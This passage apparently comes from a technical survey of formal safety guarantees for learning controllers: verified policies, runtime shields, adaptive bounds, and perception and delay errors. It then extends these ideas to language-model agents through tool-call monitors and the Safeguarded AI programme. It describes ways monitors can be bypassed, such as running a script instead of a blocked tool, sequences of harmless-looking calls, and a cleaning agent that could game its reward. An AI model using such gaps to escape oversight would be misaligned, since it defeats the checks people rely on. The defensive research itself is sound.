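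They then trained a second network to be easier to verify. It had only two layers of 16 neurons, and other cars often braked suddenly during its training. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard braking, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in those regions produced thousands of crashes.

A few of the crashes seemed to contradict the dL proof, because they happened even when the car braked fully. The simulator caused them by calculating the motion in coarse time steps. With finer steps, those crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

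Tests and verification disagree because tests sample likely situations, while a proof has to cover every possible situation. Some counterexamples may lie in states the policy would rarely reach, so a failed check doesn't mean an accident is likely. But an engineer who dismisses these counterexamples as unlikely is making a claim about probabilities and no longer has a hard guarantee of safety.

Failed checks are useful for retraining, as the cruise-control example shows. But retraining doesn't always work, and the second highway network shows that a small network and a harsher simulator may not be enough.

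### Verifying part and shielding the rest

An engineer can still use a network that is safe in most states but not all. *Verification-Guided Shielding* divides the input space into regions where the network is provably safe and regions where it may be unsafe, and uses a shield only in the latter.

A fast program repeatedly splits the input space and tests samples from each part, until a part seems safe or is not worth splitting further. Marabou then tries to prove that each seemingly safe region is safe, and any region with a counterexample counts as unsafe. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions in one task. Searching them all at every step would take time, so the program merges neighbouring regions into larger ones. A merged region may include some safe states, which makes the shield run more often than necessary but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

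The first task was a simple two-dimensional navigation problem, and the second used a robot that finds its way without a map. The researchers measured how much longer an episode took to compute than with the network alone:

| Task | Shield always on | Shield only where needed | Share of steps with the shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29% to 45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1% to 62% |

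The full shield in Particle World changed at most 11% of the actions, so it was redundant for most of them. The formal proofs for that task took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a computing cluster. For Mapless Navigation, the researchers skipped the formal step to save time, so the faster results in that row have only a probabilistic guarantee.

The absolute slowdowns depend on the shield. The researchers gave it 1,000 logical formulas to check, far more than the few lines of arithmetic in JSC's controller monitor for the car. Skipping a monitor that simple would save little time, and checking whether a state lies in a verified region could take longer than checking the action.

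The two parts must also use compatible definitions of safety. If the network check only rules out an immediate collision, the system may enter a shielded region where no safe action remains. The network's verified actions must keep the system inside the shield's invariant set.

### A verified policy or a monitor?

A verified policy needs no run-time correction, which avoids problems such as jerky motion and the search for a good fallback action. The network also behaves in operation exactly as it did in the analysis, so engineers can study its performance without considering when a filter will intervene.

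But the proof holds only until the network is updated. Rechecking the cruise-control network takes minutes, which is practical for occasional releases. The aircraft networks take from 20 minutes to several hours, and a policy that learns continuously would change long before the check finished. Verification also requires access to the network's weights. Corsi and colleagues, who developed the dynamic shields for unknown buildings, point out that a company that buys its controller from a supplier may not have that access.

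A controller monitor keeps the machine safe with a network of any size, including one that is still learning, but only if the monitor runs correctly and on time at every step. A poor network can still go into service behind a monitor, and constant intervention may then make the machine safe but useless. Running a verifier first would reveal that problem, so it is worth doing even if the monitor stays on.

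Verification against a dL envelope seems the better choice for a small network that rarely changes, if the verification succeeds. For large or frequently updated networks, a monitor is the realistic option at present. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because many small networks failed the check and the 2026 reachability proofs cover at most six state variables.

Policy verification and justified speculative control (JSC) depend on the same model of the machine, and verifying the network does not show that the model is accurate. After a successful proof, an engineer can remove JSC's controller monitor but still needs the model monitor, because only the model monitor can detect weaker brakes or a slippery track.

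## What happens when the model or the sensors are wrong?

In the earlier example, wet rails cut the train's braking rate from 5 to 4 m/s². When the train is moving at 10 m/s with 25.4 m left, the proof allows it to accelerate. If it does, a second later it needs 18 m to stop but has only 14.4 m.

As with the car on the wet road, the model monitor detects the fault only after the first second of braking. By then the train is moving at 8 m/s with 4.4 m left, so no action can stop it before e.

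| Method | After the first second of braking | Speed at e |
|---|---|---|
| JSC | lifts all restrictions | 5.4 m/s if the learner keeps braking, 9.0 m/s if it accelerates |
| Original shield | allows every action until someone resets it | the same |
| Backup controller | keeps braking | 5.4 m/s |

The backup controller again does best, although it never detects the fault.

A shield on a coarse grid might have avoided the accident by luck. If its speed cells are 2 m/s wide, it treats a train at 10 m/s like one at almost 12 m/s, and lets it accelerate only if it has at least 32.6 m. With the weak brakes, the train needs 29 m. This margin comes from rounding, so a train already travelling at nearly 12 m/s gets much less of it.

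The simplest remedy is to assume weak braking from the start. With a braking rate of 3 m/s², the model lets a train moving at 10 m/s accelerate only if it has at least 35 m of track ahead, which would have kept it safe. On dry rails, though, this wastes almost 10 m of track every time. One second of braking on open track would have revealed the true rate, because the train would have slowed from 10 m/s to 6 m/s instead of 5 m/s. Several methods use such observations to relax a cautious model while the system runs.

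### Acting safely under several models

Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* replaces JSC's single model with a finite set of models. Each has its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. At every step, the algorithm, called model update learning, does the following:

1. It discards every model whose model monitor rejects the last transition.
2. It collects the actions that pass the controller monitors of all the remaining models.
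3. It lets the learner choose among those actions.

The train might start with three models:

| Braking rate in the model | Track needed to accelerate at 10 m/s | Predicted speed after braking for 1 s from 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 25.4 m | 5 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 29 m | 6 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 35 m | 7 m/s |

At first the train needs 35 m, because the action must be safe under all three models. If it then brakes for a second and slows to 6 m/s, only the second model is consistent with that change in speed. At 6 m/s the train may accelerate with 15 m left, whereas it would have needed 17.7 m under the most cautious model.

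JSC stops restricting the agent's actions when the model fails. With several models, a failure removes only the failed model's restrictions, and the other models continue to rule out unsafe actions.

Under the safety theorem, every state the learner visits is safe if one of the initial models is accurate, even if nobody knows in advance which one. The proof is by induction. The accurate model's monitor accepts every real transition, so that model always stays in the set. Every action must therefore pass that model's controller monitor, and the model's safety proof covers the next step.

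However, the condition is easy to violate. Suppose the true braking rate is 4.5 m/s². After one second of braking, the train is moving at 5.5 m/s, which refutes all three models. The published algorithm then lets the learner take any action, because "safe under all remaining models" is trivially true when no models remain. The guarantee fails even though the true rate is well within the range the engineer considered. Models that cover ranges, such as 3 to 4 and 4 to 5 m/s², would avoid this.

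False alarms also do more damage than in JSC. A single one, perhaps from a noisy speed reading, would permanently discard the accurate model.

A larger set of models is more likely to contain an accurate one, but it allows fewer actions. The theorem requires at least one action that is safe under every remaining model. For the train, braking is always such an action. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop might have no such action if the pedestrian may step either left or right.

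**Choosing informative actions.** The three train models make the same prediction about acceleration, so a learner that only accelerates can't distinguish them. Fulton and Platzer therefore add a version that sometimes requires an action for which the models predict different outcomes, provided that the action is safe under all of them. They prove that the probability of eliminating all wrong models approaches 1 if every state offers such an action for each wrong model. This condition fails when the train is stationary, because braking then has no effect, but a short test on open track would be enough to distinguish the models.

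**Where the models come from.** Writing and proving each model separately takes a lot of work, so Fulton and Platzer provide a library of updates that change a model and its proof together. One update adds a disturbance to the equations and adjusts the controller's tests to match. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. A third constructs linear equations of motion, a controller and a proof from recorded data and a safety requirement. These updates take too much computation to run easily during operation, so engineers mostly apply them in advance.

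Fulton and Platzer tested model update learning on adaptive cruise control with an unknown factor that scaled the car's acceleration. The factor stayed fixed within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, model update learning had no safety violations, 204 fewer crashes than JSC, and more reward. The comparison shows the value of having the right model available, since the new method's set of models included the correct factor while JSC relied on a single model. The experiment doesn't show what happens if the correct model is missing from the set.

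In a second test, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might enter a crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full set of models when the car moved from the first task to the second. This is necessary because observations at the intersection give no information about the pedestrian. Restoring the models is safe only if every state in which the first task can end is a safe starting state for the second.

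### Proofs with unknown parameters

A finite set of models does not suit a quantity like a braking rate, which can take any value in a range. Adaptive shielding, Feng and colleagues' generalisation of JSC, uses one proof that contains the unknown quantity as a symbol. The controller uses only a bound on the true value, and this bound can improve during operation.

For the train, let L be a lower bound on the braking rate. The controller may accelerate if at least

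vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2L

metres are left. An engineer proves once that this rule is safe for every true braking rate and every L that does not exceed it. With L = 3 m/s², a train at 10 m/s needs 35 m. If measurements show that the brakes achieve at least 3.86 m/s², it needs only 29.7 m, and the engineer doesn't have to prove anything again.

Besides the usual proofs about the invariant, the framework requires proofs that the controller has at least one action available in every state in the invariant, and that each rule for computing a bound from measurements is valid. Better bounds must also never turn a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one, because the agent could then lose its safety guarantee as it learns.

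**Bounds from noisy measurements.** Suppose each measurement of the braking rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², and the accepted chance of a wrong bound is one in a million. A single measurement then needs a margin of 4.75 standard deviations, or 1.43 m/s². A reading of 4 m/s² therefore gives a lower bound of only 2.57 m/s², which is worse than the 3 m/s² the engineer already knew. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin by a factor of 10, so an average of 4 m/s² gives the bound of 3.86 m/s² used above.

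Averaging is harder when the unknown quantity varies from place to place. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, a train runs on a track of unknown slope. The slope changes its acceleration by f(x) at position x, and f can change by at most k per metre. A measurement ωᵢ at position xᵢ therefore says something about nearby positions too. With weights λᵢ that add up to 1, an upper bound on f(x) is

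Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + zσ√(Σ λᵢ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error and z depends on the accepted chance of a wrong bound. The first part is smallest if the agent uses only the closest measurement. The second part is smallest if it spreads the weight over many measurements.

The agent can learn this trade-off by trial and error, because a poor choice makes the bound looser but not invalid. The learned rule earned a return of 9.1 both on irregular tracks with accurate sensors and on smooth tracks with noisy sensors. One fixed rule earned 9.6 in the first setting but only 6.4 in the second, while another earned 8.5 and 8.7.

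### Spending a safety budget

Any bound computed from noisy data may be wrong. The agent therefore starts with a safety budget ε, the accepted probability of a violation over the whole run. Each time it computes a new bound, it chooses a probability of error for that bound and subtracts that probability from the budget. If the remaining budget is too small, the shield skips the update.

Feng and colleagues prove that the entire run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The error probabilities of the individual bounds add up to at most ε, so the chance that any bound is ever wrong is at most ε. If all the bounds are right, the logical proof rules out a violation.

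The guarantee doesn't weaken as the run gets longer, whereas under a fixed risk limit per step, the total risk can grow with every step. Once the agent has used up its budget, it keeps its existing bounds and can continue indefinitely at no additional risk. But if each training episode gets a new budget, the risk adds up across episodes. The aircraft experiment described below used a budget of one in 10 million per episode, so the chance of any violation over its 10,000 or so episodes could be up to 0.1%.

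Two rules prevent the agent from exploiting the statistics. The agent must choose which measurements to use without seeing their values, and it may not use the same measurement in more than one control cycle. Without the first rule, it could measure the brakes 100 times and keep the most favourable reading. Reusing measurements would allow a subtler form of this selection, because each measurement affects the agent's next action and therefore which states and measurements follow.

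### What adaptation gained in the experiments

In the aircraft experiment, the agent had to avoid an approaching aircraft while deviating as little as possible from its planned altitude. If the other aircraft was following the rules of a collision-avoidance system, it would never accelerate towards the agent's altitude. Otherwise, the agent had to assume the other aircraft might make the worst possible manoeuvre.

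The agent could get two independent pieces of evidence that the other aircraft was following the rules, one from a radio call and one from its path. Each was wrong about a non-compliant aircraft once in 10,000 cases. One piece was not enough for a budget of one in 10 million, but the chance that both were wrong was one in 100 million, so with both the agent could make a gentler manoeuvre.

Feng and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent and with a fixed shield in the style of JSC. All three agents received estimates from measurements, but only the adaptive shield used them to relax its restrictions. The figures are averages over three runs:

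| Task | Training crashes, unshielded | Return, unshielded | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Crossing a river at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Train on a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

No agent crashed in training or testing with either the fixed or the adaptive shield. In the aircraft task, the adaptive shield recovered almost all of the return that the fixed shield lost. In the river task, a robot had to find a bridge at an unknown position. It could never cross with the fixed shield because it was never certain enough where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and move along the bank until it saw the bridge.

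These results are good evidence that adaptation makes a proven shield more useful, but weaker evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, because each simulator satisfied its shield's assumptions. The budget also has to be small to be useful. With a budget of 10% per episode, a train on smooth tracks with noisy sensors earned a return of 10.2 instead of 9.1, but crashed 124 times on average during training. The theorem allows that many crashes, since 10% of at least 4,000 episodes is at least 400.

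The method needs more expertise than a shield computed from a finite model, but KeYmaera X could prove 27 of the 32 proof obligations in the case studies automatically or with trivial help. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Shielding took at most 15% of the training time, even in unoptimised Python.

### Changes after the measurements

Adaptive shielding would have prevented the accident in the opening example if the rails had been wet from the start, because the train would have begun with a cautious bound and relaxed it only as far as the measurements justified.

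Suppose a train measures its brakes on dry rails and raises L, its lower bound on the braking rate, to 4.86 m/s². If rain starts halfway through the journey and reduces the true rate to 4 m/s², L stays at 4.86 because bounds of this kind can only tighten. The published algorithm also has no model monitor that could reject the new behaviour. An engineer could instead model the braking rate as a function of time with a maximum rate of change, much as the aircraft example treats the other aircraft's speed. Measurements would then count for less as they aged. A sudden change, such as oil on the rails, would still violate the assumed maximum.

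*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers hidden conditions such as friction or gravity from recent transitions, and a shield that blocks actions the inferred model predicts to be dangerous. The method needs no hand-written equations for the dynamics, and it adapted well to unfamiliar conditions in simulation. However, the theorem relates prediction errors to the average rate of safety penalties, so it doesn't rule out individual accidents.

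The statistical assumptions matter as much as the method. Feng and colleagues argue that guarantees based on Gaussian processes, such as the recovery method of Goodall and Belardinelli, depend on assumptions that are almost impossible to check by experiment. An assumed limit on the steepness of a railway track is much easier to check. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also adapt to data, but assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed.

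Changing the shield can also disrupt learning. Brorholt and colleagues updated their shields during training, and the first update, after 1,000 episodes, usually changed the shield the most. It made previously unavailable actions available, so the agent effectively faced a new environment.

### When the sensors are wrong

All the calculations so far assume that the controller has accurate values for the train's position and speed. JSC makes the same assumption about every variable in its model. Its model monitor can detect some sensor errors but misses one of the most dangerous kinds.

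Suppose the position sensor always overstates the distance to e by 2 m. It reads 25.4 m when only 23.4 m are left, so the train accelerates, then brakes at full force and stops 2 m past e. The model monitor returns true throughout because it compares each reading with the previous one, and a constant error cancels out.

A speed sensor that reads 1 m/s too low is easier to detect. When the train accelerates from a measured 9 m/s, the model predicts it will travel 10 m in the next second, but the position readings show 11 m. The monitor rejects this transition, but that may be too late. At a measured 9 m/s, the rule allows the train to accelerate with 22.1 m left, but its true speed of 10 m/s requires 25.4 m.

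If the error has a known limit, an engineer can add a margin. With position errors of up to 2 m, the train at 10 m/s should accelerate only if the sensor reads at least 27.4 m. The limit is hard to justify, especially when the sensor is a camera connected to a neural network.

### Finding objects in images

A proof about distances can't be applied directly to pixels. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a separate neural network to find the objects that matter for safety and report their positions. A controller monitor from a dL proof checks each proposed action against these positions, and a random safe action replaces any action that fails the check. The learner still uses the whole image, so it can respond to things the object detector ignores, such as items to collect.

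The safety theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The detector reports the position of every relevant object to within a fixed maximum error.
- The initial state is safe, and a safe action is always available as long as the agent takes only safe actions.
- The model of the environment allows every transition that can really happen.
- The model of the controller allows every effect that an action can really have.

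Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems, but that seems too optimistic for the first one. A detector can miss a pedestrian entirely, rather than get the pedestrian's position slightly wrong, and its test accuracy can't rule out such a miss.

The theorem also concerns the positions reported by the detector, so an engineer has to include the detection error in the safety property to make the real objects safe. If the detector locates both the train and the point e to within 0.5 m, the measured distance between them can be wrong by up to 1 m, so a train moving at 10 m/s needs a reading of at least 26.4 m before it accelerates. The model of the environment has to allow for the error too, because a stationary object may appear to move by up to 1 m between two images if the error changes direction.

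The team tested the method on four simple simulated tasks and compared it with PPO, the ordinary learning algorithm on which it builds:

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with monitor | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting symbols | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
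| Cleaning up | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle created new messes, and the agent earned a reward for removing each one. The agent could earn more reward by hitting obstacles, but the monitor prevented this without any change to the reward function.

The images contained simple shapes, and the team could train the detector on artificial scenes made from one picture of each object and one background. The experiments show that a proof about positions can protect an agent that learns from images, but not that a detector for real roads would meet the first assumption. The method also uses no model monitor, so it would not detect the weak brakes in the opening example.

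### Allowing for several possible readings

If nobody can guarantee a maximum error, the perception system can report a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in this set.

The sets come from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Engineers run the perception network on labelled images held out from training and measure how far they must widen its estimates to include the true state in, say, 95% of cases. The same widening then includes the true state for at least 95% of new images, if they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

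This condition is hard to satisfy here because the shield affects where the agent goes, and therefore which images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the safety guarantee they want. They suggest collecting new labelled images with the shield in place and repeating the calibration, but leave this to future work.

Even a valid 95% guarantee for each image is weak over a whole run. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the sets contain the true state over 30 steps is only 21%. Raising the guarantee to 99.5% per image raises that chance to 86%, but it also makes the sets larger, so fewer actions are acceptable in every state they contain.

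The experiments confirm this trade-off. The task was to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway, using simulated camera images and only 15 possible combinations of position and heading. With 95% sets, the aircraft left the taxiway less often and completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that used a single estimate. With 99% or 99.5% sets, the shield often ended up allowing no action. This may be acceptable on a taxiway, where the aircraft can stop and request help, but an aircraft in flight would need another fallback.

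(For perfect sensors, Scarbro and colleagues do prove a bound on the risk of a whole run, provided that the shield always leaves at least one action. But the risk compounds as it does for other per-step limits. With the strictest limit in their tests, 10%, the bound over 30 steps is 96%.)

### Keeping track of every possible state

Some sensors are accurate but incomplete. Suppose a track sensor reports only which 10 m stretch the train is in. It shows 20 to 30 m left, and the train is moving at 10 m/s. The shield has to assume 20 m, so it forbids acceleration. If the train brakes for one second, it travels 7.5 m and has 12.5 to 22.5 m left. If the sensor still reports 20 to 30 m, the train must have 20 to 22.5 m left.

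Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields for agents that cannot observe the full state. A program tracks the belief support, which is the set of all states consistent with past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if, for every observation that might follow, the new set of possible states still has a safe way to continue.

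The program needs a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. If the only requirement is to avoid unsafe states, the list may include transitions that never happen, as in an ordinary abstraction. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the list has to be exact, because a nonexistent transition out of a dead end could make that state look acceptable.

Carr and colleagues tested this on six grid-world tasks. With one common learning algorithm, the average number of violations over 5,000 episodes was:

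| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

With the gradual approach, the agent learned to avoid most violations by itself, but only the permanent shield eliminated them. Agents that were given the set of states they might be in, but no shield, still took unsafe actions because that set doesn't show which states an action could lead to.

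Sometimes the safest action is to look around. In one task, the agent had to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot, and it could scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the robot could be in too many places, the shield blocked moves that might end in a collision, and a scan then narrowed down where it could be. In the river task, the robot likewise had to learn about scanning with its lamp by trial and error.

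The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. The grid worlds had a few hundred to a few thousand states, and their shields took minutes at most. The local shields in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* help keep the computation manageable for larger environments.

### When observations arrive late

A delayed sensor gives accurate readings of an earlier moment. Suppose a train's data are one second old and show it moving at 10 m/s with 40 m left. The controller can account for the train's acceleration since then and calculate that it is now moving at 12 m/s with 29 m left. The delay does not affect safety as long as the model predicts the train's motion exactly.

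Other road users are less predictable. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), a pedestrian can move 1 m in any direction every half second. If the observation is three steps old, the pedestrian may be up to 3 m from the reported position, so the car's next action has to be safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached.

A program computes such a shield by solving the usual game between controller and environment, except that the controller has to choose each action several steps before it observes the state in which the action takes effect. The shield therefore stores the last observed state and the actions chosen since then. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the delay. The program limits this growth by solving the game for short delays first and ruling out the lost states, since a state that is lost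 with a delay of one step is also lost with a longer one.

For the pedestrian example, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay, 9 seconds with a delay of one step and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. In a realistic driving simulator, longer delays made the car brake earlier, and the car avoided collisions in all the tests. The shield also intervened on and off, because it kept preparing for manoeuvres that the other car or pedestrian didn't make.

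Cano Córdoba and colleagues made the model more cautious by overstating the car's acceleration and understating its braking power. Even so, rounding errors in the pedestrian tests occasionally took the game to a state with no safe action. No violation followed, but the theorem doesn't cover such states. The theorem also requires a known maximum delay, which is hard to guarantee on a wireless connection. *Towards Responsible AI* extends the method to shields that can store fewer past actions than the delay would require.

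A delay also makes faults in the machine harder to catch. If the data were one second old, the speed reading that reveals the train's weak brakes would arrive about a third of a second after the train passed e.

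## Do these guarantees carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by calling tools, such as a database search, an email program or a command line. The methods described so far carry over if the safety rule concerns the tool calls. A monitor can enforce "check who is asking before opening an order" as strictly as a shield enforces the limits of a water tank. Proving that the agent never harms anyone would require much more than checking its tool calls against such rules.

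All the earlier methods rely on four things:

| Requirement | Train | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| A formal safety property | Never pass e | Easy for the order of tool calls, hard for "never send a harmful message" |
| A safety model that covers reality | Equations of motion and a minimum braking rate | Feasible for a database, but not for how people will react to an email |
| An observable state | Position and speed | The calls and their results are on record, but people's intentions are not |
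| An action known to be safe | Braking | Refusing a call is often safe, but not halfway through a payment |

If an agent can write and run code, blocking its "delete file" tool does not stop it from deleting files, because it can run a script that deletes them. A rule against deletion has to apply at a point that every deletion passes through, such as the operating system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

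Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Their proposal has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

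JSC has the same structure, with *plant* as the world model, *safe* as the specification and KeYmaera X as the verifier. The proposal is far broader, and its examples include translating computer code, diagnosing diseases and stabilising the climate.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties rank at level 3 of 7 for specifications, while level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. A sound proof ranks at level 9 of 10 for verifiers. By this standard, the train proof has a strong verifier and a modest specification.

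The proposal also includes a run-time monitor that checks for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If it finds any, the main AI controller can be switched off. Switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe, so Dalrymple and colleagues also want a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. This is the fail-safe response of the Simplex architecture, not JSC's speculation. In their self-driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The weaker assumptions matter because a backup that relies on the same wrong braking rate as the main controller may take over too late.

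Developers can also limit how long the system runs before it must pass verification again, which shortens the period each proof has to cover.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Dalrymple launched a programme to pursue these ideas at Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

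Dalrymple has since stopped the selection of a team for the programme's specialised machine-learning research. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the research to its software tools and cancelled the planned second phase of its work on physical systems.

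In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director and now concentrates on open-source tools that let AI agents produce formal models and proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, £22 million of the programme's £59 million supports eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

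Most of this work uses AI agents to prove that other software is correct, not that the agents themselves are safe. But the proofs can help contain the agents, since an agent can't escape through a flaw that a proof has ruled out. For physical systems such as energy networks, Ammann still envisages a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a guarantee that covers the combination.

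### Enforcing rules on tool calls

Other researchers have built monitors for the tool calls of existing agents, such as Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its rules can specify what must happen before or after a call, and conditions that every call to a tool must meet. One rule for an online shop lets the agent open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email and the result matches the order's owner. Rules can also refer to the shop's database through read-only functions that the tool developers supply.

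Agent-C checks each call before it runs:

1. The language model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the record of the run so far and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
3. An automatic solver, Z3, determines whether any continuation of this record could satisfy all the rules.
4. If so, the call runs. Otherwise, the model has to generate another one, and after a set number of failures Agent-C records an error instead.

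If Z3 can't find an answer in time, the call doesn't run. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard just the rejected call and continue from the text before it, but it has to resubmit the whole prompt to a commercial model.

The team used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. It contains 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, and the team added 17 hostile tasks to each, in which the customer wants something that the rules forbid. One of the alternatives they tested was *AgentSpec* (2025), a system whose rules consist of a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user for confirmation. The results for the shop were:

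| Model | Guard | Ordinary tasks with a violation | Hostile tasks with a violation | Ordinary tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 62.3% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 15.9% | 2.0% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 0% | 0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 7.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 0% | 0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 8.1% | 29.4% | 71.0% |
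| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 0% | 0% | 73.6% |

The zeros follow from the theorem, as in the first JSC experiment. The last column is more informative because it shows that the guard didn't make the agents less useful. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which counts any task with a violation as a failure. The airline results were similar, except that Qwen3-32B completed slightly more tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may break fewer rules when unguarded.

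Agent-C made ordinary tasks take 44% longer with Qwen3-32B, an average of 480 seconds instead of 333. Hostile tasks took 79% longer. That seems acceptable for customer service, where a delay is inconvenient but not dangerous.

Two systems from November 2026 use Lean, a programming language and proof checker. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a verifier checks tool calls against a policy written in Lean and can suggest repairs that come with a proof. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while guarded agents made none. When the guarded agents received feedback, their success rate did not change significantly.

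*Tether* (2026) also checks the policy itself, because a long policy can easily contain mistakes. The user states an invariant, for instance that secret data never reach the agent. A language model then tries to prove in Lean that no sequence of calls the policy allows can break the invariant, or looks for a counterexample. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model.

### Single calls or whole runs?

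A proof in *Tether* covers runs of any length. It resembles the dL proof behind JSC. The policy takes the place of the verified controller, and the language model can choose any call the policy allows.

Agent-C has one theorem about whole runs and another about single calls, which guarantees that after each permitted call, some continuation could still satisfy the rules. For a rule about what must come *before* a call, this guarantee keeps the whole run safe, because no later call can repair a violation.

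Rules about what must come *after* a call are harder to guarantee. Suppose a travel-booking agent must follow every charge with a booking, and can book only after a check has returned "available". Agent-C lets the agent charge the customer first, because the check might still return "available". If the flight is sold out, the customer has paid for a booking the agent can't make. A shield would treat the check's result as outside the agent's control, so it would allow the charge only after a successful check.

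The second theorem doesn't exclude this outcome, because it covers only runs that end normally. Agent-C ends a run with an error if a required call is still missing. An engineer can avoid the problem here by adding a rule that the check must come before the charge.

Both theorems also assume that no other program changes the tools' data. But a warehouse could ship an order after Agent-C checks that it is still pending and before the agent cancels it.

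Some attacks consist of tool calls that each look harmless. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most existing defences use rules about single calls or prompts. It examines whether monitoring whole sequences detects more attacks, and whether current benchmarks record enough information to tell. The evidence for these systems is still limited, and most of the figures above come from one family of customer-service tasks.

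### Can anyone model people and institutions?

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal. The most serious is that the world may be too complex to model adequately, especially where people are involved. They suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, as JSC does with disturbances. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

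Allowing for every possible behaviour keeps the proof sound but may make it useless. If the recipient of an email might do anything with it, no email is provably harmless, so a provably safe agent could never send one. Assuming a smaller set of behaviours would let the agent do more, but someone would have to justify leaving the others out.

They also argue that sufficiently accurate models should be possible, because an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well. But planning only requires predicting the intended course of events, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a model is safe to rely on, since errors can also enter through observations, memory or the evaluation of plans. *Foundation World Models for Agents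 that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that a program can formally analyse, with a measurable error, but this is mostly a research agenda so far.

Another reply is that a proof can allow for an imperfect model. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof about 500 steps still supports 61% confidence that the real system stays safe, though this is far below the assurance people expect of an aircraft.

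The more convincing reply is to choose problems that don't require a model of people. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain pathogens. The rule "never send a secret file to an outside address" also fits, because it applies at the interface between the agent and the email program, so the proof doesn't depend on what the recipient does.

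### Rules that miss the harm

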